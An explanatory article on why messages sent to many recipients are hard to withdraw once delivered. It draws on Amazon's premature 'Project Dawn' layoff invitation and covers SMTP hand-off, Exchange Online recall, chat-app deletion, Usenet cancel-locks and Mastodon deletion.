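# Why one-to-many messages cannot be recalled once delivered

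## What happens to a message sent to many people

A broadcast is one message, or a batch of near-identical messages, sent to many recipients. Company-wide emails, newsletters, text alerts and public posts all count, whether a person or an AI agent drafted them. Recipients mostly read broadcasts on systems the sender doesn't control, so a mistake noticed only after delivery can be hard or impossible to fix. Some mail programs offer a recall, which tries to remove a delivered message from recipients' mailboxes or devices, but it works only under certain conditions.

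### Amazon's "Project Dawn" message

On Tuesday 27 January 2026, an executive assistant at Amazon sent employees of Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud-computing division, a calendar invitation for the next day. The invitation was titled "Send Project Dawn email" and contained a draft email about layoffs, as FashionUnited reported in *Amazon unintentionally announces layoffs in mistaken email sent to employees*. Project Dawn was Amazon's code name for the job cuts. From its title, the invitation appears to have been a reminder to send the email later. If so, employees received the text a day early.

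The draft was in the name of Colleen Aubrey, a senior vice president at AWS. In it, Aubrey told staff that affected colleagues in the United States, Canada and Costa Rica had already been told they were losing their jobs. They had not been told, according to a Reuters story that Allwork.Space published as *Amazon Flubs Wednesday Layoff With Errant Internal Email To AWS Staff* (2026). An employee who had received no notice could reasonably have concluded from the draft that their job was safe.

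Employees wrote on Slack, a workplace chat service, that the meeting disappeared from the schedule almost immediately, but Reuters and Bloomberg had the text. Bloomberg's story, *Amazon Sends Premature Layoff Email to Workers Fearing Big Cuts* (2026), is timestamped 03:13 UTC on Wednesday, which was still Tuesday evening in Seattle. Later on Wednesday, Amazon (2026) published a note to staff from its head of human resources, Beth Galetti, announcing the loss of about 16,000 roles. Bloomberg's report of that announcement, *Amazon to Cut 16,000 Corporate Positions to Trim Bureaucracy* (2026), is timestamped 12:20 UTC, about nine hours after its first story. The meeting was due to start at 5 a.m. Pacific time (13:00 UTC), according to Business Insider's *Some Amazon employees get 'Project Dawn' calendar invitation discussing upcoming job cuts*, so the news was official before then.

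Reuters had reported the previous Friday that Amazon meant to lay off thousands of corporate employees that week, and the company had already planned the AWS layoffs for Wednesday. The mistaken invitation changed only how some staff found out and what they believed overnight. Hallam (2026), in *Amazon cuts more corporate jobs in post-pandemic downsize*, described it as unsettling for employees.

### From draft to action

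A broadcast passes through several stages, and the sender's options shrink along the way.

| Stage | What happens | What the sender can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The author writes the message and chooses the recipients | Change or delete anything |
| Queue | The sender's system holds the message until it can transmit it | Stop the transmission |
| Hand-off | Another party's system accepts the message, and the sender's system stops being responsible for it | Nothing, without that party's help |
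| Delivery | The message arrives where the recipient can read it | Try a recall, if the system has one |
| Reading | The recipient learns the content | Send a correction |
| Copying | The recipient forwards, photographs or prints the message, or software backs it up | Ask the holders to delete their copies |
| Action | Somebody does something because of the message | Repair or compensate |

A calendar invitation is a message, so adding attendees can send them whatever text it contains. People who would check an email three times before sending it may not take the same care with a calendar entry, so a draft kept there is easier to send by accident.

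The stages also do not always follow the order in the table. Automatic backup or forwarding can copy a message before anyone has read it. More importantly, the recipients of one broadcast do not move through the stages together. One may have forwarded the message to a reporter while another's copy is still in the sender's queue. A cancellation (an instruction to stop further transmission) can stop the queued copy, but it leaves delivered copies in place.

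### Hand-off in internet email

Email between organizations travels by the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), which governs the exchange between the computer sending mail, called the client, and the computer receiving it, called the server. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, publishes such rules in a numbered series of documents called RFCs.

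The published version is RFC 5321, Klensin's *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (2008). A revision exists, Klensin's *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol* (2025), but it had not yet become an RFC in early November 2026. The RFC Editor, which publishes the series, is holding it until its companion documents are ready. One of those, Klensin and Murchison's *Applicability Statement for IETF Core Email Protocols* (2026), was itself still in the publication queue on 4 November. The wait makes little practical difference, since the revision clarifies the older rules without changing how the protocol works. It is the current text, and it sets out the transfer of a message as follows:

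1. The client connects and identifies itself with the command EHLO. The server replies with a list of the optional extensions that it supports.
2. With the command MAIL, the client gives the sender's address, to which any error reports will go.
3. With the command RCPT, the client names a recipient. It repeats the command for each further recipient, and the server accepts or refuses each address.
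4. With the command DATA, the client begins to transmit the text. A line containing only a full stop marks the end.
5. The server stores the message and replies "250 OK".

Until the server sends that last reply, the client can cancel the message. The RSET command makes the server discard the sender's address, the recipients and the text, and the server must also drop an unfinished transfer if the connection breaks. The reply marks what Klensin calls "a formal handoff of responsibility for the message", and RSET has no effect on the message afterwards. The other commands check an address, expand a mailing list, request help, test the connection or end the session. None of them applies to a message the server has already accepted.

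The protocol allows extensions that add new commands, and someone could in principle write one to recall messages. But a client can use an extension only with a server that offers it, so a recall command would work only at receiving organizations that chose to install it.

SMTP has no recall command, which fits its purpose of delivering mail reliably. A server that has replied "250 OK" must protect the message against crashes, reboots and disk failures until another system takes responsibility for it or somebody deliberately discards it. After that reply, delivery no longer depends on the sender's computer. If delivery fails, the server must normally notify the sender.

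Klensin recommends that the client transmit only one copy of a message when many of its recipients use the same server, with a separate RCPT command for each recipient. A single "250 OK" can therefore complete the hand-off for hundreds of people at once, after which the sender cannot recall the message.

Delivery can also be slow. If a receiving server is down, the client keeps the message in its queue and tries again. Klensin suggests two attempts in the first hour and one every two or three hours after that, and says that a client should generally keep trying for at least four or five days. Someone who discovers a mistake ten minutes after sending can check the queue first, because copies still there are the only ones the sender can be certain of cancelling.

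Cutting off a transfer that is already under way is less certain to stop the message. The protocol allows ten minutes for the final "250 OK" to arrive. The server may already have accepted the message during that wait, so a sender who disconnects then cannot tell whether it went out.

The sender may not know where an accepted message ends up, either, because "250 OK" shows only which server has taken responsibility for it, not who will read it. That server may be a relay that passes the message on to another server, which may do the same. An address may stand for a mailing list with many members, or it may forward everything to a different mailbox without the sender's knowledge, a practice that Klensin calls common. Some accepted messages never reach a reader because the receiving organization filters them out as spam.

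Hand-off in this strict sense needs two parties, so it doesn't happen when the sender and recipients share one organization's mail system. The organization still controls the mailboxes after delivery, and its administrators may be able to delete the message from them. Amazon sent its invitation to its own employees. If the message stayed on the company's systems, Amazon kept technical control of the original copies. It still lost control of the text because copies had reached reporters.

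### What "undoing" can mean

People who want a message back may want any of three things. The most literal is to remove every copy, so that no mailbox, phone, printout or backup still holds the text. Recall functions are designed to do this in the mailboxes they can reach.

A sender may care more about preventing further reading than about deleting stored copies, and it is possible to do either without the other. If a message contains only a link to a document, revoking access stops people from reading the document even though every email remains. Deleting the Amazon invitation from every employee's mailbox on Tuesday night would have removed the original copies, but anyone could still have read the passages that Reuters and Bloomberg had quoted.

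The most demanding meaning of "recall" is reversing what readers have learned or done, which deletion cannot do. An AWS employee who read the draft on Tuesday would still have known about Project Dawn on Wednesday, whether or not the invitation was still in the calendar. If the employee had since phoned a recruiter or told a partner that the danger had passed, deletion would not have undone those conversations either. A correction, meaning a later message in which the sender says that an earlier one was wrong and what is true, can change what such a reader believes but cannot make them forget what they learned.

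Depending on what was wrong with a message, a sender can sometimes undo its effects even when removing the copies fails completely. Suppose a company announces a staff meeting for the wrong day. If everyone learns the right day before anyone has rearranged plans, the thousand copies of the wrong announcement still in mailboxes hardly matter.

### Two kinds of audience, two kinds of error

A closed list is an audience for which the sender has every address, such as the staff of a company, so the sender can write to all of them again. An open audience is one that the sender cannot list, such as the readers of a public post. Once someone on a closed list forwards the message, it also has readers whom the sender cannot name. A second message to the original list will reach those readers only if somebody forwards it too. Amazon's audience on Tuesday was at first a list of invited employees, but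 by the evening it included anyone who read the business news.

A false-content error is an untrue statement in a message, such as a school telling parents it will be closed on Monday when it will be open. A disclosure error reveals something true to people who should not have it. For example, a clinic might email its patients with all their addresses visible, so each patient learns who the others are.

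The school can correct its error in a second message, and most of the damage may be over by Monday morning. The clinic's mistake was revealing a list of addresses, which a correction can't undo. An apology may even draw attention to the list and lead more patients to look at it.

Amazon made both errors in one message. The planned cuts were real and unannounced, so telling employees about them on Tuesday was a disclosure error. The message also said that affected colleagues had already been told, which was a false-content error. Any honest correction, such as "nobody has been told yet", would have confirmed that layoffs were coming. This may be part of the reason Amazon did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment, though a company about to make mass layoffs has other reasons to keep quiet.

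### The argument for irreversibility

The argument for treating a broadcast as irreversible has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Control passes at hand-off. Once another party's system has accepted the message, the sender cannot remove it without that party's cooperation.
2. Some recipients read or copy the message before any recall takes effect.
3. Corrections miss some of the people who read the original.
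4. Therefore safeguards must act before hand-off.

The claim about control concerns technical systems, and it holds for email sent between organizations over SMTP. It may not hold when one company runs the servers for both ends of a chat, or for everyone who reads a post, because that company can delete a message in ways that no email sender can.

The more people receive a message, the more likely it is that at least one of them will open it before a recall takes effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that each recipient independently has a 1 in 200 chance of doing so. With one recipient, the recall is almost sure to come in time. With 1,000, the chance that nobody has opened the message is 0.995^1000, or less than 1 percent. Real recipients are not independent, since they sleep at the same hours and alert one another, and the true chance may be much higher or lower than 1 in 200. Even so,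 if the aim is that nobody sees the message, a recall that is good enough for one email may be nearly useless for a company-wide mailing.

The claim about corrections depends more on the audience. On a closed list, the sender can write to everyone again, and the correction misses only those who do not open it or do not take it in. With an open audience, the sender does not know whom to address.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the few recipients the recall misses matter. They do not matter when the error is a misspelled name, but even one reader may be too many when the message contains a medical record. A recall that reaches nine mailboxes in ten is still worth attempting when the message is harmful, though nobody should rely on it when deciding whether to send.

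Safeguards applied before a message is sent slow down every broadcast, including those with nothing wrong in them. An evacuation order that waits an hour for approval can do more harm than one sent immediately with a misspelled street name.

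## Checking whether an email can be recalled

Whether a recall can remove an email depends mainly on who runs the recipients' mailboxes. An organization that uses Exchange Online, the hosted mail service in Microsoft 365, can delete a message from its own staff's mailboxes after delivery. It can also delete messages at other organizations that have agreed to allow this, using a feature that Microsoft began releasing in August 2026. It cannot remove a copy from Gmail. A sender can sort the recipient list into these groups before sending the email.

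According to Microsoft's *Recall or replace a sent email*, recall is not available for personal Microsoft accounts with addresses ending in @outlook.com, @hotmail.com, @live.com or @msn.com. Their owners can use only "undo send", which works because the service waits a few seconds before sending the message.

### How recall works in Exchange Online

Microsoft released its current recall in 2023. Its own servers do the deleting, and the recipient's computer plays no part. Microsoft's *Cloud-based Message Recall in Exchange Online* (2023) introduced the feature, and the company's technical documentation, Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall*, adds detail. Together they give these steps:

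1. The sender opens the message from the Sent Items folder in Outlook, Microsoft's mail program, and chooses to recall it. The sender can also ask for a replacement message to go out.
2. Outlook sends a recall request to every recipient. The request is itself an email, with the subject "Recall:" followed by the original subject.
3. Software in Exchange Online intercepts each request.
4. The software tries to hard-delete the original from each mailbox, so that recipients will not find it among their deleted items either. It can remove the message from any folder except Drafts and Sent Items.
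5. If a mailbox is temporarily unavailable, the software keeps trying for up to 24 hours and then records a failure.
6. The sender receives an email, usually within 30 seconds, with a link to a report that gives the status for each recipient.

Recipients can use any mail program that synchronizes with Exchange Online. The message disappears from a phone or laptop when the device next connects to the mailbox, so a phone in flight mode still shows it.

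Microsoft says that recalling a message from tens of thousands of people is still quick, but that collecting the results for the recall report can take 30 minutes or more. In 2023 the report could cover only about 50,000 recipients. Someone who has just sent a harmful message to a whole company may therefore have to start on a correction before knowing how many copies are left.

Company-wide announcements often come from a shared address such as "HR News", and the recall report works badly for these. A sender can recall a message sent from a shared mailbox but can't open the report, because that requires signing in as the mailbox, which nobody can do. When a message is sent on behalf of a distribution list (one address that stands for many people), the email about the report goes to every member of the list, and none of them can open the report. The email's subject line includes the original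 subject, so a sender trying to remove a message quietly may alert hundreds of colleagues to the recall.

Administrators can look up the result of a recall in the message trace, Exchange's log of what happened to each email. The trace lists a recall request as "Failed" even when the recall succeeded, because Exchange discards the request after processing it. The actual result is in the detailed entry for that request.

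Outlook starts a recall from the copy of the message in Sent Items. It has no copy of a newsletter sent through a separate bulk-mailing service, so it cannot recall one.

Several settings also determine what a recall can do. An administrator can check them in a minute, preferably before an emergency.

| Setting | Default | What changing it does |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud recall | On | Turning it off brings back the older Outlook recall |
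| Recall of messages already read | On | Turning it off leaves every opened copy in place |
| Maximum age of a message | 365 days | Administrators can choose any limit from 5 minutes to 10 years |
| Notice to recipients | Off | Turning it on tells people that the sender has recalled a message |

The age limit and the notices date from Microsoft's *Exchange Online Message Recall Updates* (2024). Until then, recipients were not notified of recalls, which confused people who had read a message and later could not find it. Administrators can now notify either all recipients or only those who had read the message. The second option is better when a message disclosed information by mistake, because notifying people who never opened it would only draw their attention to the disclosure.

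### Why the older recall failed more often

Outlook had a recall command for years before 2023, but it depended on the recipient's computer. The request arrived in the inbox next to the original message, and the recipient's copy of Outlook for Windows had to act on it. Motlow State's *Recall or replace an email message that you sent*, a college help page, shows how many things had to go right:

- If Outlook processed such requests automatically and the original was still unread, Outlook deleted the original and told the recipient.
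- If automatic processing was off, the result depended on which of the two emails the recipient opened first. Opening the original first made the recall fail.
- If the recipient or an automatic rule had moved the original to a different folder from the request, the recall failed whether or not anyone had read the message.
- If the recipient had already read the original, it stayed where it was, and Outlook told the recipient that the sender wanted to delete it.

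The last outcome could be worse than no recall, because it drew attention to the message. A sender who heard nothing also couldn't tell what had happened. According to the University of British Columbia's *How to Recall an Email Message in Outlook on Windows*, senders got a notification only when the recipient checked their mail in Outlook on a PC.

Microsoft's 2023 post gives two success rates for this older version, about 50 percent in the text and 40 percent in a table. The table lists the new version at above 90 percent, and in the text Microsoft calls it "more than twice as effective". That fits the 40 percent figure but not the 50 percent one, because more than twice 50 percent would exceed 100 percent. Practical 365's *Follow Up Improvements for the “New” Message Recall* (2024) also uses 40 percent, and adds that 800,000 people a day were trying to recall messages.

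The improvement is probably real, because the new design removes most of the causes of failure listed above. But the 90 percent figure is unreliable for planning. Microsoft based its comparison on several months of use by its own employees, and recall may be easier in their mail setup than at a company halfway through a move to the cloud. Failures are also unlikely to be spread evenly across recipients. If one office still keeps its mailboxes on a local server, the recall will fail for that whole office but may work for everyone else.

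The two rates also measure different things. The old recall removed only messages marked as unread, so a success generally meant that the recipient had not opened the message. The new version also deletes read messages and counts them as successes. A sender who sees "succeeded" next to a name therefore knows that the copy is gone from the mailbox, but not whether the recipient read it first.

### What a successful recall leaves behind

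Even when the report shows a success for every recipient, some copies can remain:

- **Manual forwards.** If a recipient passed the message on by hand, the forwarded copy stays.
- **Forwards by inbox rule.** The same is true when a rule that the recipient set up in their inbox forwarded or redirected the message.
- **Automatic forwards to outside addresses.** Recall can follow automatic forwarding to another mailbox within the organization, but not beyond it.
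- **Public folders.** These are shared folders that many employees can open. Microsoft excludes them from recall by design.
- **Copies under legal hold.** An organization that expects a lawsuit may have to preserve its employees' mail. If a mailbox is under such a hold, the recalled message still turns up in eDiscovery, the search tool that lawyers and investigators use.

Replies can also preserve the text. Anyone who quoted the message in a reply has the quoted text in their Sent Items folder, which recall does not search, and the recipients of that reply have it too.

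An administrator may be able to retrieve a hard-deleted message even without a legal hold. Everywan, a company that manages Microsoft 365 for businesses, concludes from Microsoft's documentation in its post *Cross-tenant recall* that the message normally stays in a hidden recovery area for 14 days, or 30 at most. Someone who recalls the wrong message therefore has a short time to get it back. If the message disclosed a secret by mistake, the secret remains on the company's systems during that time, even though employees can no longer see it.

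Exchange Online cannot delete a message from a colleague's mailbox if the mailbox is hosted on the organization's own servers, even if the colleague has the same kind of address as the sender. Some companies send every message, including internal mail, through an outside service that scans it for malware or adds a signature. Recall failed for such mail until 2024. It now works if the administrators have set up the connections properly and the outside service does not change the headers of the recall request.

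The sender can answer most of these questions by sending a harmless test message to one colleague in each office, recalling it and reading the recall report.

### Recalling mail from another organization

Many guides give two conditions for recall that are no longer reliable: the message must stay within one organization, and the recipient must not have opened it. Microsoft's help page still gave both in late August 2026, and Engadget's *Why you shouldn't rely on Outlook's ability to recall emails* repeats them. The condition about unopened mail has been out of date since 2023, as Microsoft's technical documentation explicitly states. A sender who believes this condition still applies may not try to recall a message that some people have read, although a recall could still stop them from rereading or forwarding it.

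Until the summer of 2026, Exchange Online could recall a message only if the sender and recipient belonged to the same organization. Microsoft calls each organization's separate area within the shared cloud service a tenant. That July, its notice to administrators, *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026), announced that a tenant could let named outside tenants recall messages they had sent to its users.

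The receiving organization's administrator must turn on cross-tenant recall with a typed command and then add the sender's tenant to a list of those allowed to recall. The feature is off by default and the list starts empty, so turning the feature on does not by itself allow anyone to recall. The sender uses the ordinary recall command. Exchange then deletes the in-house copies and checks with the other tenants whether it may delete theirs, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Cross-Tenant Message Recall and Duplicate DDG Detection Enhance Exchange Online Messaging* (2026). Petri's *Exchange Online to Add Cross-Tenant Message Recall with Admin-Controlled Trust* explains that if a tenant has not given permission, the recall fails there and the sender gets a notification.

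None of this helps with recipients who use another mail service. According to Office 365 IT Pros, for example, a sender can do nothing about a confidential email that goes to a Gmail or Proton address by mistake.

Some Microsoft 365 customers may not have the feature yet. Microsoft planned to begin the release in mid-August and finish in early September, while Petri gave mid-September as the end date. Microsoft's public roadmap entry, *Introducing Exchange Online Cross-tenant Message Recall* (2026), listed the status as "Rolling out" when it was last changed on 18 August. Topedia's *Cross-tenant Message Recall in Exchange Online* still expected completion in September as of 30 August, and showed a recall report that included outside recipients. The release has probably finished by now, but Microsoft does not appear to have confirmed it. An administrator can check for the feature by trying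 the command Set-CrossTenantRecallConfiguration. If Exchange does not recognize the command, the administration software may just be out of date, and Everywan advises updating it first.

It is also unclear whether an outside sender can delete messages that recipients have already read. An organization can block this for recalls by its own staff, and Everywan asked whether the same setting would apply to outsiders. Topedia reports that cross-tenant recall does not use the existing settings, which suggests that this one would not apply. But according to Microsoft's notice, one setting, the one for notifying recipients, carries over. Two partner organizations that need to know could test it together.

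### Why a partner might say no

In 2023 Microsoft ruled out recall from other organizations, citing "privacy and legal reasons". Tony Redmond, who has written about Microsoft's mail systems for decades, could not see why privacy should stop senders from withdrawing their own messages, but suggested other grounds for objecting to recall in a 2024 article for Practical 365.

Redmond objected to recalling delivered email partly by comparing it to paper mail. Once the postal service has put a letter in someone's mailbox, nobody would accept the sender taking it back out. His more practical concern was record keeping. Suppose a supplier emails new delivery instructions, a warehouse manager follows them, and the supplier then recalls the email. The manager can no longer show why the goods went to that address. Everywan makes a similar point about law firms, accountants and engineers who agree contracts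 by email and rely on the messages as the evidence of what the parties agreed.

Fraud is another worry. Redmond described an attacker who plants false information in an email and then recalls it to remove the traces. An allow list keeps out strangers, but Everywan points out that companies would put their regular suppliers and accountants on it, the same senders criminals impersonate in invoice fraud. Everywan acknowledges that a criminal who controls a supplier's account can already do worse than delete mail, such as send false invoices in the supplier's name. Recall would also let the criminal remove the false invoice once the victim had paid. This would be harder than usual to investigate because Exchange does not record recalls in the mailbox audit log, where an administrator would naturally look for a missing email.

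An organization can address much of this concern by setting its mailboxes to keep deleted mail for longer, so that a recall removes the message from view without destroying the record. Everywan recommends doing this before allowing any outsider to recall mail. But even an organization with good records has little reason to agree, because a customer who lets a supplier recall mail can't recall its own mail from the supplier unless the supplier also gives permission. Without that permission, the customer accepts a small risk to save the supplier from embarrassment.

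Everywan expects the feature to be most useful to corporate groups that have several tenants after buying other companies. A sender writing to subsidiaries should ask whether they have enabled it. For a mailing to customers, suppliers or the press, it is safer to assume that none of the recipients have enabled it.

If a partner has not given permission, the sender can still phone its administrators and ask them to delete the message. This is slower and depends on their goodwill, but the partner gives up no lasting control over its mailboxes.

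### An example with 10,000 recipients

Suppose a company emails 10,000 people. Of these, 6,000 are its own employees, with mailboxes in Exchange Online. Another 1,000 work for a partner that permits the company to recall mail, and the remaining 3,000 use other mail services or work for organizations that have not given permission. Suppose also that recall succeeds for 90 percent of the mailboxes it can reach.

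| Recipients | Copies sent | Copies deleted | Copies remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own employees | 6,000 | 5,400 | 600 |
| Partner that permits recall | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 3,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 6,300 | 3,700 |

If a message goes to N people, and recall can reach R of them and succeeds for a fraction s of those, then N − s × R copies remain. With N = 10,000, R = 7,000 and s = 0.9, that is 10,000 − 0.9 × 7,000 = 3,700 copies.

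Better recall software would only modestly reduce the number of copies left. If recall worked for every mailbox it could reach, 3,000 copies would still remain. Without the partner's permission, 4,600 would remain at a 90 percent success rate. With the older Outlook recall, at a 40 percent success rate and with only the company's own employees within reach, 7,600 would remain.

The 90 percent assumption is uncertain, especially for the partner, because Microsoft published its figure three years before recall could work across tenants. The table also leaves out forwarded copies, so more than 3,700 copies could exist even if the assumption is right.

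If the message contained false information, all 10,000 recipients need a correction, not only the 3,700 who still have the message. Some of the other 6,300 will have read it before it vanished, and they now believe something untrue and no longer have the email to check.

The calculation is most useful before the message goes out. In this example, 81 percent of the remaining copies belong to people whom recall could never have reached. If only employees need a sensitive detail, the company can leave it out of the version for everyone else. Recalling the employees' version with 90 percent success would then leave 600 copies of that detail instead of 3,700, not counting forwards.

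### Sending access instead of the content

A sender can also keep the content on a server they control and email only a way to reach it, most simply a link to a document that opens only for people on a list. The sender can then revoke access whichever mail service the recipients use, and this also blocks the link in forwarded emails. In the example, the sender could cut off the 3,000 recipients whom recall could not reach, without anyone's permission. The sender can also correct a false statement in the document, and anyone who opens the link later will see only the corrected version.

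Gmail's confidential mode applies the same idea to an ordinary-looking email. Google keeps the text and attachments on its servers and sends the recipient an email with a link to them. Gmail users see the text in the usual place, while people on other services have to open the link and may need a passcode. The sender chooses an expiry date and can withdraw access earlier. Gmail also disables forwarding, copying, printing and downloading for the recipient. However, the subject line is sent as normal email, so recipients can read a subject such as "Layoffs on Wednesday" without opening the message, and it stays in their inboxes after the sender withdraws access.

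In Microsoft 365, the sender or an administrator can revoke some encrypted messages, depending on how the recipient reads them. Recipients outside the organization may get a link to a web page where they sign in to read the message, and revoking the message blocks their access to it there. Revocation does not work if the recipient's Outlook decrypts the message directly in the inbox.

Some encrypted email can be recalled if it was sent within one organization. In a 2024 notice, Microsoft extended recall to encrypted email for customers with its E5 licence, the most expensive of its standard business plans. The sender has to start the recall in the web version of Outlook or the new Outlook, because the command is unavailable for encrypted messages in classic Outlook.

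Withdrawing access to a linked document comes too late for anyone who has already opened it, and they may have saved the file or photographed the screen. Links are therefore most effective when the sender notices the mistake early. If the document service records who opened the file, the sender also has a list of people to contact. A recall report shows only whether the deletion worked, so it cannot provide that list.

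For a mass mailing, this control means that fewer people will read the message. Some will not follow a link, and others will be on a phone without the right password. An unexpected email asking thousands of employees to click and sign in also looks much like phishing, which companies train their staff to ignore. Losing some readers may be acceptable for a salary table or a list of patients, where a leak would be worse than people reading the message late. Instructions for an emergency, such as a building closing because of a gas leak, should be in the email itself.

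## Checking whether posts, chats and public alerts can be withdrawn

Outside email, a sender can often delete a message after it has gone out, but the effect depends on the channel. Telegram removes the message from its own servers. WhatsApp sends recipients' phones an instruction to remove it. On Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers, the author's server sends other servers a request to delete their copies, which their operators can refuse. A government can stop transmitting an emergency alert to mobile phones, but it cannot remove the alert from phones that have already received it.

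### Deleting a chat message for everyone

Chat apps usually offer two kinds of deletion. One recalls the message by removing it for everyone. The other removes it only from the sender's own view of the chat, so a sender who picks this option by mistake in a hurry can no longer see the message, but everyone else still can.

The time limit for recalling a message varies widely between apps. iMessage users have two minutes, according to Apple's *How to unsend messages on your iPhone*, and Signal users have 24 hours, according to Signal's *Delete for everyone*. WhatsApp raised its limit from a little over an hour to two days and 12 hours in August 2022, according to Tom's Guide's *WhatsApp now lets you delete messages two days after sending them* (2022). *WhatsApp tips and tricks*, by the consumer group Which?, gives the limit as two days, which is the safer figure to plan with. Telegram dropped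 its 48-hour limit for private chats in March 2019, as it announced in *Taking Back Our Right to Privacy*.

If a manager posts a salary table to the wrong group at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody notices until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later, the manager can still delete it on Telegram. On WhatsApp, even the longer limit will have expired three hours earlier, and Signal's limit will have expired on Saturday evening.

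A deletion request made within the time limit can still fail, because on some apps the recipient's phone has to delete the message. WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp silently adds some protections to block invalid revoke requests* describes how this worked in an earlier version of WhatsApp. The service sent each recipient a new message containing the ID of the one to remove, and the recipient's app deleted the message with that ID. At first the app checked only the ID, but WhatsApp later made it check the message's age too, which stopped people from deleting messages after the time limit.

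As with email recall, an offline phone keeps the message until it reconnects. Someone with an altered app that ignores deletion instructions could keep the message for good.

Old software can have the same effect by accident. For an unsent iMessage to disappear for everyone in a conversation, they all need iOS 16, iPadOS 16.1, macOS Ventura or a later version. Apple warns that people with older systems may still see the message. Signal promises only a "best effort" to delete a message from every device that received it in that chat. If someone quoted the message in a reply, the quotation stays.

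The apps also differ in whether recipients can tell that a message was deleted. WhatsApp leaves a notice. When the feature arrived, Price (2017) pointed out in *Now WhatsApp Allows You to Delete Messages* that this lets recipients know the sender has something to hide. iMessage puts a similar note in both people's copies of the conversation, and Telegram leaves no mark. As with email recall, deleting without a notice suits a disclosure error that few people have seen. It can be a drawback for a false-content error, because people who read the message aren't told that the sender has withdrawn it.

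Editing is often better than deleting when a message only contains a mistake. WhatsApp allows edits for 15 minutes. According to Apple's *Manage safety settings in Messages*, iMessage allows up to five edits in the same period, and the corrected text appears where readers will look for it. But recipients can read earlier versions in the edit history, so editing an iMessage does not hide a secret. People with older Apple devices get the new text as a separate message beginning "Edited to".

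An iPhone cannot edit or unsend text messages sent by SMS, which it uses when iMessage is off. Schools, clinics and shops that text everyone on a list generally use SMS too, because it reaches any mobile phone. They should assume that they cannot withdraw these messages.

### Services that keep the messages on their own servers

Telegram keeps ordinary chats on its servers and syncs them to each user's devices, so it can delete a message without relying on every recipient's phone to carry out an instruction. In a private conversation, either person can delete any message for both of them at any time, according to Telegram's general FAQ. In a group, ordinary members can delete only their own messages, but administrators can also delete other people's.

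For broadcasts, the more important feature is the channel, in which an organization posts to an unlimited number of subscribers. When an administrator deletes a post, it disappears for all of them, according to Telegram's *Channels FAQ*. The sender has technically kept control of the original, however many people received it. This exception to the hand-off rule arises when one company runs the whole service.

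The exception covers only the original post. A copy that a subscriber has forwarded to another chat is a separate message. Telegram also lets outside developers build their own apps, so somebody could write one that saves posts before their authors delete them. Withdrawing public posts on other social networks run by a single company has much the same limits.

Bots on Telegram have less time than people do to delete a message. Bump.sh's *Use this method to delete a message*, a copy of the instructions for developers, gives them 48 hours. An AI agent that posts to a channel through a bot account could therefore be unable to remove its own post on the third day. The channel's owner can still delete the post by hand, if the owner is reachable and knows about the problem.

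It helps if a second person has permission to delete the sender's messages on whichever service the sender uses. In a WhatsApp group, for example, an administrator can remove a message while its author is asleep or on a plane. An organization can test this in a few minutes by having one person post something harmless and another delete it.

### How Usenet handled withdrawals

Usenet, a discussion network that began around 1980, has no central company that could delete a post. A user sends a post to one server, which copies it to neighbouring servers, and they pass it on. Soon many servers hold the post, each with its own administrator.

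Usenet's designers still gave authors two ways to deal with mistakes. An author can send a cancel message, a request to withdraw the original that spreads from server to server like any other article. Despite its name, a cancel message attempts a recall as well as a cancellation, since it applies to copies that servers already hold. An author can also post a replacement with a Supersedes header field to request that servers remove the older version.

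Under RFC 1036, the 1987 Usenet standard, a server checked a cancel message by comparing its sender's address with the address on the original article. But anybody could type somebody else's address into that field. Forgers used this to remove other people's articles, and many administrators responded by setting their servers to ignore all cancel messages. Authors then couldn't withdraw their own mistaken posts from those servers either.

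The remedy in Baeuerle (2018), in *Cancel-Locks in Netnews Articles*, published as RFC 8315, depends on a hash, a calculation that is easy to perform but practically impossible to reverse. It works like this:

1. Before posting, the author's software calculates a key from a secret that it keeps and the article's unique ID.
2. The software hashes the key and publishes the result in the article's header, in a field called Cancel-Lock.
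3. If the author wants to withdraw the article, the software sends a cancel message containing the key itself, in a field called Cancel-Key.
4. Each server that supports the system hashes the key it has received and compares the result with the lock on the original. If they match, the request came from someone who had the key.

Leaving out the steps that convert the data to plain text characters, the recommended calculation is

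K = HMAC(secret, user ID + message ID)

lock = SHA-256(K)

HMAC is a standard way to combine a secret with other data, and SHA-256 is a widely used hash. A forger can see the lock but cannot calculate K from it. The software can recalculate each article's key from the secret, so it doesn't need to store the keys. Each article has a different key, so revealing one to cancel an article does not let anyone cancel the others.

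Besides the author, a moderator who approved an article or the administrator of the server where it entered the network may want to withdraw it. Either can add a separate lock and later use the matching key. This is useful when an article breaks a server's rules and its author refuses to remove it.

Nobody may add one of these locks or change an existing one once the first server has released the article to the network. An author whose software did not add a lock cannot use this system after discovering a mistake, no matter how good their other proof of identity is.

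A server does not have to delete a post even when the cancel request carries a valid key. Baeuerle's system lets an administrator tell genuine requests from forged ones, but it does not change the rules for handling cancel messages. Administrators who switched off cancel messages because of forgery now have a reason to accept authenticated ones, though any who want to keep everything still can.

### Deletion on Mastodon and Nostr

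Newer networks without a central operator have made forgery much harder, but they still depend on other people's willingness to delete. Mastodon servers exchange posts through ActivityPub, a protocol that the World Wide Web Consortium published as a standard in 2018. When someone posts publicly, their server sends copies to their followers' servers. If the author later deletes the post, the server sends another message, called a Delete activity, that identifies it.

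Under the ActivityPub specification, a server that receives a Delete message should remove its copy of the post if the post belongs to the sender. It may leave a placeholder called a Tombstone to show that a post used to be there. "Should" is weaker than "must" in a technical standard, and the specification includes a warning that nothing in the protocol can enforce deletion on another server.

A Mastodon author's deletion request can also miss copies. The author's server has a record of where it sent the post, but another server or a search engine may have fetched a copy from somewhere else. A server that has been offline for a long time may also miss the request. If a post contains something seriously damaging, the author can ask the administrators of servers that still show it to remove it by hand.

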